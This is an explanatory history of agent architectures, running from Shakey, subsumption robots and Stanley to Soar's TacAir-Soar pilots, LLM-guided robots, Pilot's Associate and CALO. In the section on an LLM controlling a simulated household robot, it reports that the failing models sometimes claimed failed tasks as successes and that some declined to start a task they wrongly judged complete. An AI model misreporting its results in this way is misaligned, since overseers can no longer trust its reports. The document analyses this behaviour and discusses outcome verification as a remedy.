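Raphael and colleagues describe these as planned runs with expected results, so the example explains the design but is not evidence of how reliably it worked. The recovery also depended on the model correctly recording which rooms might hold unknown objects. It listed the contents of every other room as known, and Shakey did not look for new objects there. Shakey would probably have discovered a stray box in one of those rooms by bumping into it, which would have triggered a reflex that stopped the wheels.

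DARPA's funding for Shakey ended in 1972. The agency was still interested in the reasoning problems, but not in the robot hardware.

### Brooks's objection to a central model

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, thought this way of dividing up the problem was wrong. In a system like Shakey, perception, modelling and planning are separate modules, and none of them produces behaviour until they are all connected. Perception has to supply the planner with symbols, but the right symbols depend on the task. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) illustrates this with a standard AI puzzle in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. Symbols for boxes, bananas and which objects are above others are enough to solve the puzzle, but they don't help in deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks argued that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of relying on a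 symbolic description, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

His alternative, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers that each connect sensing directly to action. His first robot, Allen, had three:

- The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger at close range, and moved the robot in the direction of the sum. A separate reflex halted it if something was right in front.
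- The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the push from obstacles.
- The highest layer picked out distant places and steered toward them, overriding the random direction.

The halt reflex worked the same way whatever the higher layers did. The robot might not have followed the highest layer's commands, so that layer measured how far the robot had actually moved and corrected the course.

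Shakey was less vulnerable to this objection than it might seem, because its vision routines looked only for what the task required. But its plans depended on the model, and SRI could keep the model accurate only because it controlled the rooms. Brooks also claimed that robots like his performed better than symbol-based ones, but this is hard to judge because the two kinds did different jobs. Allen could not have done Shakey's task, because nothing in its three layers could represent a particular door or the goal of blocking it.

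In a later reply to critics, quoted in the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks allowed partial internal models of the world but still rejected explicit goals inside the machine.

Other roboticists kept the explicit goals and adopted the fast reactions. In the three-layer architecture, a bottom layer runs tight loops from sensors to motors, a middle layer chooses which loops to run, and a top layer makes plans that may take much longer to compute. Shakey had three layers too, but it finished planning before it moved. In the later designs, the layers run at the same time, so the robot can avoid an obstacle while the planner is still searching.

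### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA returned to mobile robots in August 1984 with the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), an eight-wheeled vehicle meant to drive itself outdoors. Martin Marietta, a defence company, received an initial $10.6 million over 42 months to integrate subsystems from SRI, Carnegie Mellon and several other groups.

A colour camera and a laser scanner supplied images to a perception subsystem, which found the edges of the road and built a model of the scene. A reasoning subsystem combined this model with a script from a human test conductor and computed a smooth path. The pilot subsystem converted the path into steering and speed commands. A knowledge base held a digital map of the roads and nearby terrain. The human interface included a dead-man switch to halt the vehicle if it did something unexpected.

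In August 1987 the ALV made its first cross-country drive guided by its own sensors. In trials over about the next year, it covered several kilometres at a time, steered around isolated obstacles and completed about 75 percent of its test drives. Its top speed in these trials was 5 km/h, although it was mechanically capable of 29 km/h on rough ground. Brachman and colleagues say the main difficulty was processing the images accurately and quickly enough. Better planning could not have made up for this, because the reasoning subsystem could plan only over ground that perception had already interpreted.

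DARPA cancelled funding for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) in 1988. Brachman and colleagues class the ALV as a failure that led to decades of research on the separate parts.

### From seven miles to 132

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. None of the 15 finalists got past nine miles, and DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that the best distance was about seven. In October 2005, with the prize doubled, 23 vehicles started on a new 132-mile course and five finished.

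Brachman and colleagues' article variously gives the number of finishers as four, five and six. DARPA's report settles it at five, of which four met the time limit. Officials stopped the fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, at sunset and let it finish the next day. (Six was the number of teams that completed DARPA's 2007 race in simulated city traffic, which may explain the highest figure.)

The race tested only part of what driving requires. Two hours before the start, each team received 2,935 GPS points, with the route's width and speed limit at each one, so the vehicles did not have to plan an overall route. There was no traffic, and officials paused the slower robot when another caught up with it. DARPA had also announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course, so the race was largely a test of software.

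### How Stanley worked

Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg, finished first in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) relate the car's software to the three-layer architecture, but without the long-term symbolic planner at the top. About 30 modules ran in parallel, each at its own pace, with no master process. All sensor data carried a time stamp so that other modules could combine it correctly. Information flowed one way, from the sensors to the steering, throttle and brakes.

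Stanley drove at the lowest of three speeds, recommended by its path planner, a module that assessed the terrain and a module that monitored the car's health. This simple rule only needed the lowest recommendation to be right, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler needed reliable ratings to choose among its modules. If the lowest recommendation was too cautious, Stanley drove more slowly than necessary.

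The team credited machine learning inside the modules for much of the car's success. One module, the laser mapper, used five lasers to scan the ground ahead and marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed enough in height. But an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. The error tended to grow with the time between the two measurements, so the team replaced the fixed test with a probabilistic one that allowed for the delay. The software learned the new test's parameters while a person drove over clear ground, treating the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle hardly changed, so the mapper had not become less sensitive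 everywhere.

The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team thought it needed 35. So Stanley used ground that the lasers had just found drivable to train the camera module to recognise the road, and the camera often extended the view to 70 metres. The module could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second. Because a change of colour does not always mean an obstacle, the team let the camera affect only speed, not steering. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost.

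The team says the other reason for its success was extensive testing of the whole system. A complete prototype was running nearly a year before the race, and a separate group tested it. Their main measure was the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to intervene. This was about one mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failures. The team also left out a radar that had worked well in tests, because its driver software sometimes stalled the computer that received its data.

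Some faults appeared only in the race. The laser data stalled 17 times, for up to about a second, and the delayed data got the wrong time stamps. Because the mapper depended on accurate timing, it added obstacles to the map that did not exist. Stanley swerved noticeably around them four times, once onto the bank beside the road.

Thrun and colleagues say they believe learning and testing were important, but they did not run a race without them. The mapping results and the estimate for the camera support using learning in those two modules. They do not show that Stanley's overall design was necessary, since four other vehicles also finished, the nearest about 11 minutes behind.

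Like the ALV, Stanley had a separate way for people to stop it. DARPA issued each team a wireless emergency-stop unit, and a crew in a following vehicle could use it to halt the robot. During development, a safety driver could also switch off computer control and take over.

### An LLM in charge of a robot

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM the role that STRIPS and PLANEX had filled. Their simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, worked in a kitchen and living room. The LLM could call tools to look around, move, grab and place objects, write notes, search its records of earlier tasks and end the task with a report. The movement tool found routes with A*, a shortest-path method that SRI had invented for Shakey.

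The experiment left out most of the difficulties that had held back the ALV. The "look around" tool read object positions directly from the simulator and returned them as text, and an object stuck to the arm once the arm was close enough. The starting positions never varied. The scaffold didn't maintain a model of the world like Shakey's, so the LLM had to keep track of changes from the text in its context and notes.

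The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves. If it succeeded, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them.

| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 runs |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 runs | 66.2% of 320 runs |
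| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 runs | 75.5% of 306 runs |

All four models date from 2025, and Qwen and DeepSeek ran in compressed versions that may have performed worse than the originals, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Claude's perfect score on the swap also comes from only 16 runs, and a system with a true success rate of 90 percent would get the same score nearly one time in five.

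The models often recovered from a failed action without an explicit replanning procedure, for example by choosing another shelf when the first was occupied. Several also took "all the objects" literally and tried to put the television on the shelf. More seriously, every model that failed sometimes reported its failures as successes. DeepSeek reported success in every run, including about 75 in which the swap had failed. In some runs a model refused to start the second task because it wrongly concluded that it was already complete.

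These errors occurred even though the perception tool gave correct information. The robot could have looked around again before ending a task, but the scaffold accepted the LLM's report without checking it against the simulator. It then stored that report in episodic memory, so it could record a failed run as an example of success. Shaji and colleagues suspect this is why memory had no consistent effect on success rates, although it generally reduced the number of tool calls. They suggest having a person or a separate model verify the outcome before the agent stores it.

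## Soar and the simulated pilots of 1997

The LLM in the household robot chose each action and judged whether it had worked. Soar spreads this work over many small rules, and a fixed procedure detects when the rules have not settled a decision. In October 1997, programs built in Soar flew about 700 simulated flights in a US military exercise. People had written nearly all of the programs' knowledge, rule by rule.

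### Proposing, preferring and applying

Soar makes decisions about operators, which are steps an agent could take, either in the world (turn left) or internally (search memory for a fact). In many rule-based systems, a single rule determines both when a step is possible and what it does, and the system picks one rule to fire at a time. Soar has separate rules for proposing an operator, evaluating it and applying it.

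Laird illustrates this with a robot that has to build a tower of toy blocks in a particular place. A proposal rule suggests moving an uncovered block from the top of a stack to the table. If three blocks qualify, the rule fires three times and makes three proposals. An evaluation rule rejects any proposal to move a block that is already part of the tower. Once Soar has selected an operator, an application rule sends the command to the robot's arm.

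The evaluation rules produce preferences. A preference can rank one operator above another, rate two as equally good, mark one as the best or worst possible, or reject one. It can also be a number that estimates future reward, which Soar adjusts with experience. Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences don't settle the choice. A developer can therefore write a rule against collisions that holds from the start, whatever the robot later learns from rewards.

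Soar removes proposals and preferences when the conditions of the rules that created them stop holding, but it keeps the changes that application rules make to working memory. Otherwise, an agent counting the objects in a room could lose its count when it looked away.

### Impasses

Sometimes the preferences do not single out one operator, or Soar selects an operator that no rule can carry out. Many AI systems would choose at random at this point or stop. Soar registers an impasse, which takes one of three forms:

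- No rule proposes an operator.
- Rules propose several operators, and the preferences between them are missing or in conflict.
- The same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next, usually because no rule can carry it out directly.

Soar then creates a substate (also called a subgoal), a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. The agent runs the same decision cycle inside the substate, where it can recall past experiences, imagine the result of each option or plan several steps ahead. If it gets stuck again, Soar creates another substate below the first. Only the top level can access the sensors and motors, so rules at that level can monitor everything the agent does in the world.

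An impasse can also end before the agent finishes reasoning. In another of Laird's examples, the robot is working out which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals for the missing blocks disappear, and Soar selects the remaining proposal and deletes the substate. If time is short, the agent can also stop reasoning and accept a poor or even random choice.

The third kind of impasse lets Soar break large tasks into smaller ones. A cleaning robot might select "fetch", which no single rule can carry out. In the substate, other rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Nobody has to store these steps as a fixed sequence, since they depend on which rules match at the time.

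### From a tie to a learned rule

Suppose nobody had written rule 5 for the coat assistant, the rule that decided between its two answers. The assistant could still reach the same recommendation:

1. Rule 4 proposes "take a coat" and "no coat needed". No preference separates them, so Soar creates a substate for the tie.
2. In the substate, a rule proposes imagining the walk without a coat.
3. Another rule compares this with last week's walk, when she had no coat and came back cold, and predicts that she would be cold again.
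4. A more general rule ranks any alternative above an option that would leave the user cold. It adds a preference for "take a coat" to the top level, which breaks the tie.

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, starts as soon as that preference appears, and works backwards from it. The preference depended on the prediction that she would be cold. The prediction existed only in the substate, so chunking traces what it depended on in turn, which was the proposal to go without a coat and the record of last week's walk. These were available at the top level, outside the substate. They become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action:

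*If "take a coat" and "no coat needed" are both on offer, and the user was cold without a coat on a similar outing, prefer "take a coat".*

This is rule 5. From now on it will fire as soon as both answers are proposed, so the assistant will not need the substate. The rule omits the clouds and the name of the city, which were also in working memory, because the reasoning in the substate never tested them.

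According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate and as general as that reasoning allows. The reasoning itself can be wrong. If the user was cold last week because she was coming down with flu, the assistant missed that when it reasoned about the coat, and the learned rule will repeat the mistake. Chunking also requires reasoning that always produces the same result, so Soar does not use it for decisions that depend on numeric preferences.

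### The cost of another rule

A learned rule saves time whenever it replaces a substate, but Soar has to check which rules match on every cycle, including the many when that rule does not fire. Researchers call this trade-off the utility problem. A system can learn so many individually useful rules that finding the right one takes longer than the reasoning they replaced.

As a hypothetical example, a rule that saves 50 milliseconds of reasoning and applies once in 1,000 cycles is worth keeping only if matching it adds less than 0.05 milliseconds to the average cycle. If it adds 0.1 milliseconds, matching takes 100 milliseconds for every 50 milliseconds of reasoning the rule saves.

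A single rule can also be slow enough to cause trouble, and Soar researchers call such a rule an expensive chunk. Suppose a robot plans a route through six doors in a building where every room has three doors leading onward. With good advice about which door to try, it may need to consider only six. Chunking could turn the route into a rule with six conditions, each matching a door from one room to the next, but leave out the advice. Matching the rule then means finding every chain of doors that fits. There are 3 after the first condition, 9 after the second and 729 after the sixth, or 1,092 full and partial chains in all. The learned rule could easily be slower than the planning it replaced.

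Laird reports that the analysis needed to create a chunk adds very little overhead and that the performance gains are much larger. This overhead occurs once, when the rule is made, and doesn't include the computation needed to match the rule on later cycles. Matching takes significantly more computation as working memory grows, which Laird gives as the reason Soar keeps its long-term facts in a separate store that the agent has to query.

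### Pilots for a simulated war

DARPA wanted to train forces in very large simulated battles. Its plans for the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise called for about 50,000 vehicles and other units, but cost limited human participants to about 1,000. Existing programs could perform simple manoeuvres, but people had to manage anything more complicated, and training someone to do this took about six months.

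TacAir-Soar was DARPA's system for piloting simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Its developers began work in 1992 and wanted programs that could fly a whole mission as a human expert would. *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition* (Jones and Laird, 1997) describes the system shortly before the exercise, when it had more than 4,500 rules implementing more than 400 operators.

Most of the knowledge in these rules came from US military experts and documents. These sources describe missions and tactics as goals that break down into smaller goals, which suited Soar's substates. A pilot program could select a large operator, such as intercepting an enemy aircraft, and leave the smaller steps to rules in the substate. Other rules responded to events and could interrupt what the pilot was doing, which mattered because air combat changes quickly. The developers supplied the expertise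 instead of having the pilots learn it, so the pilots' record is little evidence for or against chunking.

The developers also avoided the perception problem that had held back the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The interface gave each pilot program its altitude as a number instead of an image of a dial, and a radar contact as a symbol with details such as heading and range. The program set a desired speed, heading and altitude, and the flight simulator calculated how to move the controls. Jones and Laird argue that a model of expert pilots' decisions can leave out reading radar and handling the controls because experts have practised these skills so thoroughly.

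It also reduced the computing power the pilots needed. TacAir-Soar was meant to control more than 200 aircraft at once, and more efficient programs would need fewer computers. Jones and Laird had expected to sacrifice some human realism for speed, but to their surprise, every change they made for efficiency also seemed to make the system a more plausible model of a pilot's thinking. This was the designers' own impression, and the evaluation covered only the simulated pilots' outward behaviour.

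### Forty-eight hours in October

Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, which ran for 48 hours without a break. The system could carry out most of the missions the US military flies with such aircraft.

Military experts evaluated the pilots by watching how they manoeuvred, used their weapons and talked on the radio. The experts did not see the pilots' reasoning, and they counted behaviour as correct if it fitted a plan that a human expert might plausibly follow. This standard suits a training exercise, which aims to give the human participants something realistic to respond to. It is looser than HARPY's error rate or Stanley's finishing time, because a plausible plan can still be a bad one.

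A simulated pilot needed no human help once it had its orders. People still chose the missions and specified the details, such as who would lead a pair of aircraft and what formation they would start in. The developers also had to anticipate what the pilots would encounter. In an earlier exercise in November 1994, surface-to-air missiles shot down some of the Soar pilots, fired from batteries the developers had not known existed.

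Language was another weak point. The simulated pilots used a large set of templates for radio messages, similar to the standard phrases the military teaches. Jones and Laird say the templates worked between programs but broke down with people, because human pilots never keep to the standard phrases in real combat.

### Into Air Force training

The Air Force had followed the project since 1993, but it made no significant effort to bring the technology into its own simulators until 1997, largely for lack of money. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe the first two stages of the move. (Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, a company set up to bring the Soar pilots into military use, so this is partly a supplier's account.)

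In July 1998, TacAir-Soar aircraft flew more than 200 sorties in RoadRunner '98, a five-day exercise for human crews in simulators. Their main job was to attack air defences and enemy airfields while other aircraft escorted them. On the first two days, they shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. This was a bad sign, because the fighting kept them from carrying out their missions. The trainees improved during the week, and by the end the TacAir-Soar aircraft almost always reached their targets, although their kills alone would have suggested that they were getting worse.

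RoadRunner also revealed faults that more casual observers had missed, such as jerky corrections in flight, because people flew near the programs in simulators with detailed graphics. As evidence that the programs were hard to tell from humans, Nielsen and colleagues mention a trainee who lost his flight leader, joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance until a controller corrected him. One confused pilot is weak evidence, especially since he saw the simulated aircraft from outside.

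The next stage was COYOTE '98, a demonstration for industry and government in which a TacAir-Soar program flew as wingman to a human pilot. Commercial software converted the pilot's speech to text and the program's replies back to speech. After about five minutes of training in the vocabulary, a new pilot could lead the program into combat. The language problem that Jones and Laird had described remained, but pilots could now work around it by learning the program's phrases.

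They had to use those phrases precisely. One human leader worded his instructions loosely, and his wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it held its course and asked him to authenticate himself with a code. The wingman was correctly following a rule about unfamiliar orders that its developers had taken from real procedures.

The Air Force also needed a way to check the simulated pilots before relying on them. The developers linked the rules to the documents and expert interviews they came from. They added a display of a pilot program's information and decision process, because the experts found its raw inputs hard to interpret.

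### What came from Soar

Soar let the pilots match thousands of rules at once, drop proposals that no longer fitted the situation and work on a small step without losing track of the mission. These abilities suit a fast-changing task, and the developers did not have to rebuild them for each mission. The rules determined what a pilot did in a given situation. They averaged about eleven per operator, and people had to work out, write and test each one. The flight simulator supplied much of the skill in handling the aircraft.

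It is hard to say how much the architecture contributed beyond convenience, because TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise and there was no system with the same knowledge in a different architecture to compare it with. The outcome does show that Soar could run a very large body of hand-written knowledge under time pressure, which many architectures never had to do. That knowledge was also specific to its task. Helicopters had their own Soar program, and the rules for air combat would not help an agent with an unrelated task such as tidying a kitchen.

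### Asking an LLM for the missing knowledge

An agent reaches an impasse when it lacks knowledge, so an impasse is a natural time to ask an LLM, but the answer may be wrong or useless. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent that learned new tasks for a simulated office robot by combining several sources of knowledge, including human instruction and an LLM. In a later paper from the same group, *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024), an agent checks the LLM's answers before using them.

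Their method, STARS, works on one object at a time:

1. The agent asks the LLM for the goal, such as where a mug from the dish rack should go. It collects several likely answers with a beam search, the method HARPY used, applied here to the words of an answer.
2. It simulates using each answer. It checks that it can parse the sentence, that it can see every object mentioned, and that the robot can do what the answer requires.
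3. If an answer fails, the agent returns it with a specific complaint, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and collects new answers.
4. The LLM picks the most reasonable answer from the list of candidates. A user can then approve or reject it.

The experiment used a simulated one-armed robot. A task counted as complete to the extent that objects ended up where the user wanted them, with any doors closed. The baseline used the LLM's most probable answer to a carefully designed prompt, without the checks.

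| Task | Objects | Completed, baseline | Completed, STARS | LLM answers the robot could not use | User's words needed for 100%, baseline and STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | Over 70% | 403 and 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 58% | 92 and 44 |
| Organise the office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 85% | 184 and 60 |

The checks and repairs accounted for most of the improvement. When the agent collected more answers and let the LLM choose among them without checks, it completed 40.0, 66.7 and 21.4 percent of the three tasks, which was no better than the baseline on groceries and worse on the others. Most of these figures come from a single run, but Kirk and colleagues ran the full method ten times on each task and the results varied by only about two percentage points. The full method also used much more computation, and tidying the kitchen took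 more than three times as much LLM text as the baseline.

The checks could not show what the user wanted. In the kitchen, every answer the robot acted on was at least reasonable, but more than a fifth of the goals were wrong. The experimenters had assumed that any mug on the table was dirty and belonged in the sink or dishwasher, but the robot could not tell a dirty mug from a clean one. When they added this assumption and a few others to the prompt, completion rose to 92.5 percent. With a user to confirm or correct the goals, the robot completed all three tasks.

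The agent also stored what it had learned as procedural knowledge, so when the user repeated the instruction, the robot completed the whole task without consulting the LLM or asking further questions. An agent that learns this way only has to get an answer once, and the user's approval makes it less likely to store a bad one.

STARS used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so its share of unusable answers is a poor guide to current models, which would probably make far fewer mistakes about what a one-armed robot can do. Answers still need checking, though, because even a better model has no information about which cupboards are in a particular kitchen, or where the user keeps the cereal, unless the system provides it.

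*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the LLM to Soar's learning more directly. Its agent recommends films and local businesses. When it reaches an impasse, it sends the LLM a structured description of the user, the candidates and the reason it is stuck. In the paper's example, the LLM recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film belongs to that genre. A converter turns these two reasons into conditions and the recommendation into an action. Chunking then generalises them into a permanent rule that proposes a candidate if it belongs to a genre the user likes.

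The rule is easy to read but very broad. If two candidates belong to genres the user likes, it proposes both, and the agent may face another tie. A deeper problem is where the rule's conditions come from. Ordinary chunking derives them from the steps that produced a result, whereas CogRec takes them from the reasons the LLM gives, which may not be what produced the recommendation. Chunking also depends on reasoning that always gives the same result, but an LLM may answer the same question differently the next time. Hu and colleagues report more accurate recommendations on three public datasets, but this overall improvement does not establish that each stored rule is sound.

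*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a stricter division of work for a robot chef. The LLM would translate the user's language and supply general knowledge. A Soar agent would check the LLM's answers against what it knows about the kitchen, and could ask the user to confirm a new fact before acting on it. Even a simple phrase can require this kind of knowledge, since "the knife" may mean the one the robot used in the previous step. Lindes and Skiker tried ChatGPT on three such language problems in separate, simple experiments. They acknowledge that the project to build the robot agent had so far done little to integrate an LLM.

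## Pilot's Associate and CALO, two large assistant programmes

In the 1980s, DARPA and the US Air Force tried to build Pilot's Associate, a program that would help a human pilot rather than take the pilot's place, as TacAir-Soar did. Brachman and colleagues compare it to a virtual backseater, the second crew member of a two-seat fighter. About twenty years later, DARPA funded CALO, an assistant for office workers. Both systems consisted of many specialised modules, but the user needed each system to act as a single adviser.

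### Five expert systems and one pilot

Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow field. Banks and Lizza (1991) describe each one in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessor tracked events outside the aircraft, and another tracked the state of the aircraft. A tactics planner dealt with immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had received before take-off. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the other four systems to the pilot.

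Lockheed's team had worked out in detail how the five expert systems would communicate, and the communication worked. But when the team first ran the systems together, the pilot got conflicting advice. Brachman and colleagues explain that each system was following its own strategy.

When Lockheed later adapted the design for submarines, a good message format was not enough to integrate the subsystems. An interface document specified every message, including units such as yards for range and degrees for bearing. But according to *Submarine Operational Automation System Phase I Final Technical Report* (Prince, 1989), the developers found during integration that they needed a completely new type of document. The subsystems all exchanged messages about plans, but each needed different information about them, and that information was scattered across the software.

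### The plan and goal graph

Lockheed's fix for Pilot's Associate was a plan and goal graph, which gave all five systems and the pilot a shared set of goals. Prince describes the rules of the submarine version, in which a goal is a state of the world to achieve and a plan is a strategy for achieving it. Any one of the plans listed under a goal is enough to achieve it, but a plan succeeds only if all the goals under it are achieved. Each subsystem keeps its own internal representation and uses the graph as a shared vocabulary.

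In an invented example, a fighter is flying home with 900 kilograms of fuel. The direct route takes 700, and the pilot has to keep 100 in reserve for landing, which leaves 100 to spare. A missile site lies on the direct route. The tactics planner recommends going around it to the north, which takes another 300 kilograms. The mission planner recommends the direct route to save fuel. Each recommendation makes sense for its planner's purpose, but the pilot has to choose between two headings.

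In the graph, both planners are working on parts of the same plan:

- Plan: return to base
  - Goal: get past the missile site
    - Plan: fly around it to the north (300 kg of extra fuel)
    - Plan: fly low through a valley (80 kg of extra fuel)
  - Goal: land with at least 100 kg of fuel
    - Plan: use only the fuel on board
    - Plan: meet a tanker aircraft

The northern route conflicts with using only the fuel on board, because it would leave the aircraft 200 kilograms short of fuel. To settle a conflict, the system goes up the graph to the lowest entry above both sides, here "return to base". There may be a rule there to avoid depending on a tanker if possible. The system then passes down the constraint that no detour may use more than 100 kilograms of fuel. The tactics planner proposes the valley, and the pilot gets one recommendation.

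This works only if someone has written a suitable rule for that point in the graph, and only if the graph contains both goals. If the developers had forgotten about fuel, the system would have had no conflict to detect. (Teams of LLM agents can also disagree in this way while understanding each other's messages perfectly well.)

Pilot's Associate also had to identify which plan the pilot had chosen. As Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990) point out in *Computer-aided fighter pilots*, it had to do so without questioning the pilot during combat. The interface therefore inferred the pilot's intentions from actions. If the pilot in the example turned north anyway, the interface could match the turn to the northern route and treat that plan as accepted, and the mission planner could start looking for a tanker.

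One action can fit several plans, though. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, list four explanations for raising the landing gear. The pilot may be climbing, abandoning a landing to try again, working on gear that failed to lock, or preparing to land on the aircraft's belly. The interface chose between such explanations using rules about the aircraft's state.

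These rules were easy to write badly because two modules can use the same name for a plan but need different knowledge about it. The planner determines what the pilot should do, so its rule for a low-thrust landing should check for a damaged engine. A developer might mistakenly use the same check in the interface, which has to recognise what the pilot is actually doing, and the pilot may be practising a low-thrust landing with healthy engines.

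### Why Pilot's Associate was not delivered

The graph could coordinate the modules' advice but could not supply abilities the modules lacked. Brachman and colleagues give the example of geometric reasoning, where nobody had a general method for recognising a manoeuvre and predicting where the aircraft would end up. This is a serious gap in air combat, because an enemy who starts to turn may be attacking or leaving, and the best response depends on where both aircraft will be seconds later.

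The system was also too slow to demonstrate live. Rouse and Hammer report that it would have run several times slower than real time. The developers instead recorded the messages between the computers and replayed them at real-time speed, so the person in the simulator could watch the mission but not change it.

Rouse and Hammer used such a replay to test the interface's choice of displays. Their only subject was a retired Air Force pilot with 5,000 flying hours who already knew the system well. They identified 22 problems in a 37-minute mission, although several were repeats of the same fault. For example, the interface had no way to represent the pilot's need to know where cooperating aircraft were. It also switched to a side view whenever the pilot had to evade a missile, whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude.

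The interface had more than 500 information requirements, each with five to ten parameters, but only one of the problems was a badly chosen parameter value. The developers had mostly handled the situations they anticipated, and most of the problems came from things they had left out. The test covered only one pilot and one mission, so it can't show how many more omissions there were.

Running the modules together also made faults harder to find. A plan could become active because a planner had proposed it or because the interface had inferred it from the pilot's actions, so either module could hide a mistake in the other. Rouse and Hammer wanted to test the interface without the planners, but the recording did not allow it.

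Banks and Lizza, who managed the programme, concluded that building such a complex system "uncovers many gaps in technology". Brachman and colleagues say the lack of a big success arguably started a mild "AI winter", a period of reduced interest and funding. But the idea survived, and the US Army put $80 million into the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year helicopter project that *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* describes as the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time.

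### CALO's many learning modules

In 2003 DARPA again set out to build complete assistants, with a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). SRI, which had built the robot Shakey, led CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. Carnegie Mellon led a sister project, RADAR, which SRI later took over.

Accounts of the project's size differ. SRI's short history, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a five-year, $150 million effort involving more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, writes in a sidebar to Brachman and colleagues' article that CALO involved more than 400 researchers from more than 25 universities. It is also unclear from SRI's history whether the $150 million paid for CALO alone or for all of PAL. All of PAL seems more likely, since Robinson's *Virtual Assistant Era Looms* reports that PAL's budget for one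 year was about $35 million.

CALO had three main functions. It managed information, for example by collecting the documents and emails a user needed for a meeting. It managed tasks and could automate repetitive ones. It also transcribed meetings and tracked what people had committed to do. Cheyer says it could draft a presentation on a subject the user chose.

Components throughout CALO learned. For email alone, separate modules predicted how urgent a message was, whom the user would copy in and which file she would attach. Other modules learned facts, rules, preferences and the topics of conversations. CALO could learn a new task from a demonstration or from spoken or written instructions.

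CALO had so many modules learning at once that they could easily reach incompatible conclusions about the same person or project. Its designers gave them a shared knowledge base and added a Probabilistic Consistency Engine to reconcile what they learned. Markov logic, which CALO's researchers worked on, is one way to reconcile conflicting conclusions. It attaches a weight to each statement. A possible state of the world becomes less likely if it makes a statement false, but not impossible. Its probability is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it.

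Suppose the email module has concluded that Ana leads the budget project, with a weight of 2, and the meeting module has concluded that Ben does, with a weight of 1. A general rule that a project has at most one leader has a weight of 3. (The names and weights are invented.)

| Who leads the project | True statements | Total weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana only | Ana leads; at most one leader | 5 | 61% |
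| Ben only | Ben leads; at most one leader | 4 | 22% |
| Both | Ana leads; Ben leads | 3 | 8% |
| Neither | At most one leader | 3 | 8% |

The system would treat Ana as the leader for now, but further evidence for Ben could reverse the order. As with Hearsay-II's ratings, the result depends on how accurately the modules rate their own evidence. Brachman and colleagues do not report how often CALO's engine reached the right conclusion, or how CALO performed without the engine.

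### A week of learning

DARPA wanted the assistants to learn "in the wild", through ordinary use and without help from programmers. Each year the integrated system had to pass a go/no-go test that measured how much its performance improved after a week of learning. Brachman and colleagues call the exercise "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", but say the pressure also led to new insights.

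The test was useful because the teams had to get all their modules running together every year, and a learning algorithm that did well alone earned no credit unless it improved the whole system.

Brachman and colleagues do not explain what was counterproductive, but a score based on improvement can favour the less useful assistant. If one assistant goes from 40 points to 60 in a week and another goes from 75 to 85, the first scores higher, although the second was more useful every day. A team working towards such a test has little reason to give its assistant good abilities from the start or to make it pleasant to use.

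This fits the experience of the team behind PTIME, CALO's scheduling assistant. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, describes how it worked:

1. The user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim".
2. PTIME turned it into soft constraints on the time, place and participants, which it could relax if no schedule satisfied them all.
3. It typically offered ten schedules, some chosen because they fitted her preferences best and others for variety. A schedule could involve moving existing appointments.
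4. The user picked one, and PTIME updated its model of her preferences by comparing that schedule with those she had passed over.

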